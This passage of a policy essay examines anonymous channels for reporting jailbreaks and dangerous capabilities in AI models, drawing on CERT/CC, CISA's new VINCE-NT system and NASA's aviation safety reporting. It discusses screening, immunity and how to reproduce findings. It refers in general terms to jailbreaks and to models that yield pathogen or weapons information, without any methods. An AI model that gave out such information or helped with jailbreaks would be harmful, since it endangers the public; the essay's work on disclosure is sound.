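A 2020 directive requires US civilian federal agencies to allow anonymous reports of vulnerabilities, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA unveils platform for cyber vulnerability disclosure* (2021). For vulnerabilities in other organizations' software, CERT/CC relies mainly on pseudonyms. CERT/CC's *For Reporters* suggests opening an account with a temporary email address and an invented display name, which is all that the vendor and other participants will see. People can also report without an account, but then they cannot take part in the case.

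CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Reporting Form* also defaults to openness, stating that CERT/CC will share the reporter's contact information with vendors and credit the reporter in any published notice unless the reporter objects. But CERT/CC's *General Policy Questions* lists a reporter's wish to remain anonymous among the factors it considers, along with unresponsive vendors and flaws that could cause nationwide damage. CERT/CC evidently regards protecting a reporter's identity as a legitimate reason to involve a coordinator.

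Americans must now also choose between two systems. French (2026), in *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, reports that on September 17, 2026, CISA launched a replacement for VINCE, the system that Carnegie Mellon had hosted since 2020. Finders can still use the older system to reach CERT/CC, but since November 17 anyone who wants CISA to act has had to use the new one. A finder who trusts a university more than a government agency should check which of the two will receive the report, and whether both systems have the same rules on pseudonyms.

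The technology behind these channels would work just as well for AI, but the channels accept only reports of vulnerabilities, which NIS2 defines as weaknesses in digital products or services that a cyber threat can exploit. A jailbreak of a commercial chatbot might qualify, but a downloaded model's ability to provide information about pathogens probably would not, so the finder would have no right under Article 12 to report it anonymously or to have anyone follow it up.

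### How aviation removes the names

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Dulles Airport, and everyone on board died. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly escaped. They told their company, which warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines. AI developers could repeat this failure, because they seldom seem to pass reports of flaws to their competitors.

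The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wanted pilots to report their mistakes but could also suspend their licenses for making them. According to *ASRS*, NASA's account of the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), the FAA expected its enforcement role to discourage reports. It therefore paid for the system but asked NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, to run it. The system opened in April 1976.

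ASRS is confidential at first and becomes anonymous later. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes the process.

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or other aviation worker sends NASA a report. The reporter's name and address are on an identification strip at the top.
2. Two analysts screen the report within five working days. If it describes a hazard, NASA can send an alert, without identifying details, to an organization that can fix it.
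3. An analyst may telephone the reporter to clear up anything confusing.
4. NASA returns the strip to the reporter as proof of the report and removes the same details from its own records.
5. NASA destroys the original report. A version without names may go into a public database, although fewer than 20 percent of reports get that far, according to FAA's *Business Rules*.

NASA can telephone a reporter before removing the name, so it gets the main benefit of knowing who the reporter is, and later leaks or legal demands can reveal much less. Reporters have to trust NASA with their names until then, and many evidently do. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) puts the total at more than 2.3 million reports. The system received about 400 a month in its early days and now generally receives more than 10,000.

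NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has issued more than 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. In February 2026 it received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts. An AI coordinator should not be discouraged if most reports lead to nothing, provided it can read them all. ASRS can read all of its reports because it employs experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics. NASA bars them from working for the FAA or an airline at the same time. A similar rule would be good for people who judge AI developers' models.

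The alerts can lead to practical repairs. After one alert about confusing taxiway markings in Los Angeles, the airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X. But NASA acknowledges that nobody can count the accidents the system has prevented. The volume of reports is good evidence that people trust ASRS, but much weaker evidence of how many lives it has saved.

### Immunity and its limits

Pilots also have a selfish reason to report. If the FAA later finds that a pilot broke a rule, it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's license, provided that all of these conditions hold:

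- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot was unqualified;
- the FAA had not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years;
- the pilot can prove that they sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they learned or should have learned about it.

A pilot can produce the returned strip to prove that they filed a report if a case arises, so the FAA does not need a list of everyone who has reported. The same arrangement could help AI researchers claim a safe harbor without giving their names in advance. A coordinator could issue a dated receipt for each report, and the researcher would reveal it only if a company sued or a prosecutor brought charges. A drop box's case key could also serve as proof, as long as the coordinator recorded what the researcher had submitted and when.

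However, a researcher who finds a dangerous capability would usually fail the first condition because, unlike a pilot who strays from an assigned altitude by mistake, the researcher was testing the model for dangerous capabilities on purpose. The people running an AI version would have to decide whether the researcher followed the rules for good-faith testing, which is harder to establish than whether a pilot misread a chart.

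The exclusions in the aviation rules would be a bigger problem. ASRS does not protect reports of accidents or crimes. NASA sends accident reports to the National Transportation Safety Board and reports of crimes to the FAA and the Justice Department, with the reporter's name attached. These exclusions are reasonable for hijackings and drug smuggling. But a finder who holds a possible nuclear design, or a British hobbyist who has saved a chemical recipe, wants protection because having or sharing the material might be a crime. If Congress copied the aviation rules for AI, the people in the greatest legal danger would get no help, and the coordinator might have to hand their names to prosecutors. A better rule would exclude people who tried to make or use a weapon and protect those who only reported what a model told them.

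ASRS also depends on receiving many reports of the same problem, while an AI channel would not. One report of a misread chart means little, but 50 suggest that the chart needs redrawing. With dangerous capabilities, one correct report may be the only warning anyone gets. A coordinator also could not rank models by the number of reports about each. NASA cautions that voluntary reports are not a representative sample of aviation incidents, and reports about AI would be similarly biased because more people test popular models.

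The value of replying to people who file reports does carry over to AI. NASA considers feedback crucial because it shows people that somebody has used their reports, and since 1979 the agency has published a monthly newsletter of lessons from those reports. A coordinator for dangerous capabilities could not publish the reports it received, but it could tell each finder through the drop box that an expert had read the case, and it could publish how many warnings it had passed on.

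### Whether anonymous reports are less reliable

Investigators of corporate misconduct tend to confirm a smaller share of anonymous complaints than of signed ones. This could mean that people who hide their names lie or guess more often. It could also mean that true anonymous complaints are harder to prove, because investigators can't ask the sender for details.

The second explanation could produce a large gap by itself, as a made-up example shows. Suppose that half of signed complaints and half of anonymous ones are true. Investigators confirm 90 percent of the true signed complaints but only 60 percent of the true anonymous ones, because some senders never answer questions. They would then confirm 45 percent of all signed complaints and 30 percent of all anonymous ones, even though both groups were equally honest. A drop box with a case key should narrow such a gap, but it would not reduce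 dishonesty.

These results are a poor guide to reports about AI. An investigator of workplace theft may have to rely on what a witness saw, while an expert can often test a claim about a model directly. No one appears to have published figures on how often anonymous reports of dangerous capabilities are accurate, and there may be few reports to count because so few channels accept them.

### A thousand strangers and fifty experts

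Even if every anonymous reporter were honest, a coordinator could struggle with the number of reports. Suppose an anonymous channel receives 1,000 reports, of which 2 percent describe a real danger. A channel for vetted finders, such as professional testers and known academics, receives 50, of which 40 percent do. Staff apply the same quick screen to both channels. It catches 90 percent of the real dangers and wrongly flags 10 percent of the other reports.

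| | Anonymous channel | Vetted channel |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 1,000 | 50 |
| Real dangers | 20 | 20 |
| Real dangers flagged | 18 | 18 |
| False alarms | 98 | 3 |
| Total flagged | 116 | 21 |
| Share of flagged reports that are real | 16% | 86% |

The screen is equally accurate in both channels. The results differ because the anonymous channel contains 980 incorrect reports, and the screen wrongly flags 10 percent of them, or 98. If an expert needs a day to examine each flagged report, finding 18 real dangers takes about a month of working days in the vetted channel and more than five months in the anonymous one.

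If AI-written submissions raised the number of anonymous reports to 10,000, and the number describing real dangers stayed at 20, the same screen would flag 1,016 reports, and fewer than one in 50 of those would describe a real danger.

This is the best argument for the 2024 early-warning proposal, under which staff would first read reports that carry a trusted person's electronic signature. It also helps explain why Barton-Cooper and Gleave want their clearinghouse to run know-your-customer checks, like those a bank makes, on everyone who submits a jailbreak. Under the signature policy, staff can still read the unsigned reports afterward, but compulsory identity checks would close the anonymous channel, and in the example that would lose the reports of half of the real dangers. Some of those finders might agree to a check rather than stay silent, but the ones with the most legal risk would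 be the least likely to.

A pseudonym could let a finder build a record while staying anonymous. The finder could sign each report with the same cryptographic key, which proves that the reports come from one person without revealing who it is. After two or three confirmed findings, the coordinator could put later reports signed with that key in the fast queue. This would reward a good record whether or not the finder had a university post. It would not help somebody with only one finding, who would still need the coordinator to look at the claim itself.

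### Checking the claim instead of the sender

A second test can provide much of the screening that a reporter's name would. Suppose staff try to reproduce each of the 116 flagged reports, and this test has the same error rates as the first but makes its mistakes independently. About 16 of the 18 real dangers would pass, along with about 10 of the 98 false alarms. About 62 percent of the remaining reports would then be real, up from 16 percent. However, the two tests together would miss about four of the 20 real dangers, and staff would have to run the second test 116 times.

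Open-weight models suit this approach unusually well. The coordinator can download the same model that the finder used, so a report needs to contain only a few things:

- the model's name, and a digital fingerprint of the file, to show that both sides have the same copy;
- any changes the finder made to the model;
- the settings, since these affect how much its answers vary;
- the prompts, or enough of a description for an expert to write similar ones.

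The finder can leave out the model's answer, which is the most hazardous part of the evidence, because the coordinator can generate its own in a secure laboratory. The prompts may be sensitive too, so the finder could hold them back until staff have replied through the drop box and arranged a safe way to send them.

Reproducing an answer proves that the model gives it, but an expert must still judge whether the answer would work. Staff may also need many attempts to reproduce it. If a model gives a correct answer once in 100 tries, they would have to ask about 300 times for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. The largest open-weight models need expensive servers, and staff would need legal permission to produce weapons information. Knowing the finder's name would not help the coordinator with any of these difficulties.

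Someone who finds a dangerous capability in a closed model has probably already revealed their identity to the developer. The developer's records may connect each prompt to an account, and the account to an email address, phone number or payment card. Quoting the exact prompt in an anonymous report gives the company the most useful evidence, but also lets it search its logs for the sender.

A coordinator could reduce this risk by reproducing the finding from its own account with new prompts and sending the company only that transcript. The company might still find the original conversation by searching for similar requests, especially if few people had asked about the subject. The coordinator would also need the company's permission to test, and the company might change the model before the coordinator finished. Anonymous reporting is therefore most reliable for open-weight models, although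 researchers who find dangerous capabilities in them also have the fewest places to report. For closed models, a promise not to punish researchers would help more than a sophisticated system for anonymous submissions.

### What anonymity costs

An anonymous finder gives up public credit, which matters to academics and to anyone who hopes to be hired as a tester. CERT/CC accepts pseudonyms on its form and can credit reporters under them, which helps a little. Payment is harder because companies generally need to know whom they are paying. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite Anthropic's argument that without legitimate, well-paid channels, a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak on the black market. An anonymous channel that pays nothing would not compete with such a buyer. It better suits people who already want to warn someone but fear the consequences.

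Hoaxes could do more damage in AI than in aviation. The Fable 5 episode showed that a report can lead the government to take a product off the market within days, so a company's rival, or an investor betting against it, might gain from a false one. If a report is signed, officials can at least ask about the sender's motives. They should therefore never restrict a model because of an anonymous report until they have reproduced the finding. Reproducing it would cause little delay if the report contained working prompts.

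The recipient also faces a risk, because strangers may send material that is illegal or dangerous to hold. CERT/CC's form accepts a file of up to 10 megabytes, and every participant in an accepted case can see the initial report. A coordinator that can't identify the sender can't ask them to delete their copies unless the sender returns with the case key.

FLARE-AI avoids part of the problem by letting people prepare a report without storing it on the website's server. But a drop box has to store messages so that staff can answer them. The coordinator could limit the first message to a few hundred words, with no attachments, and use the case file to arrange delivery of any further material. Someone could still type in dangerous instructions, so the staff who open messages would need training and legal protection.
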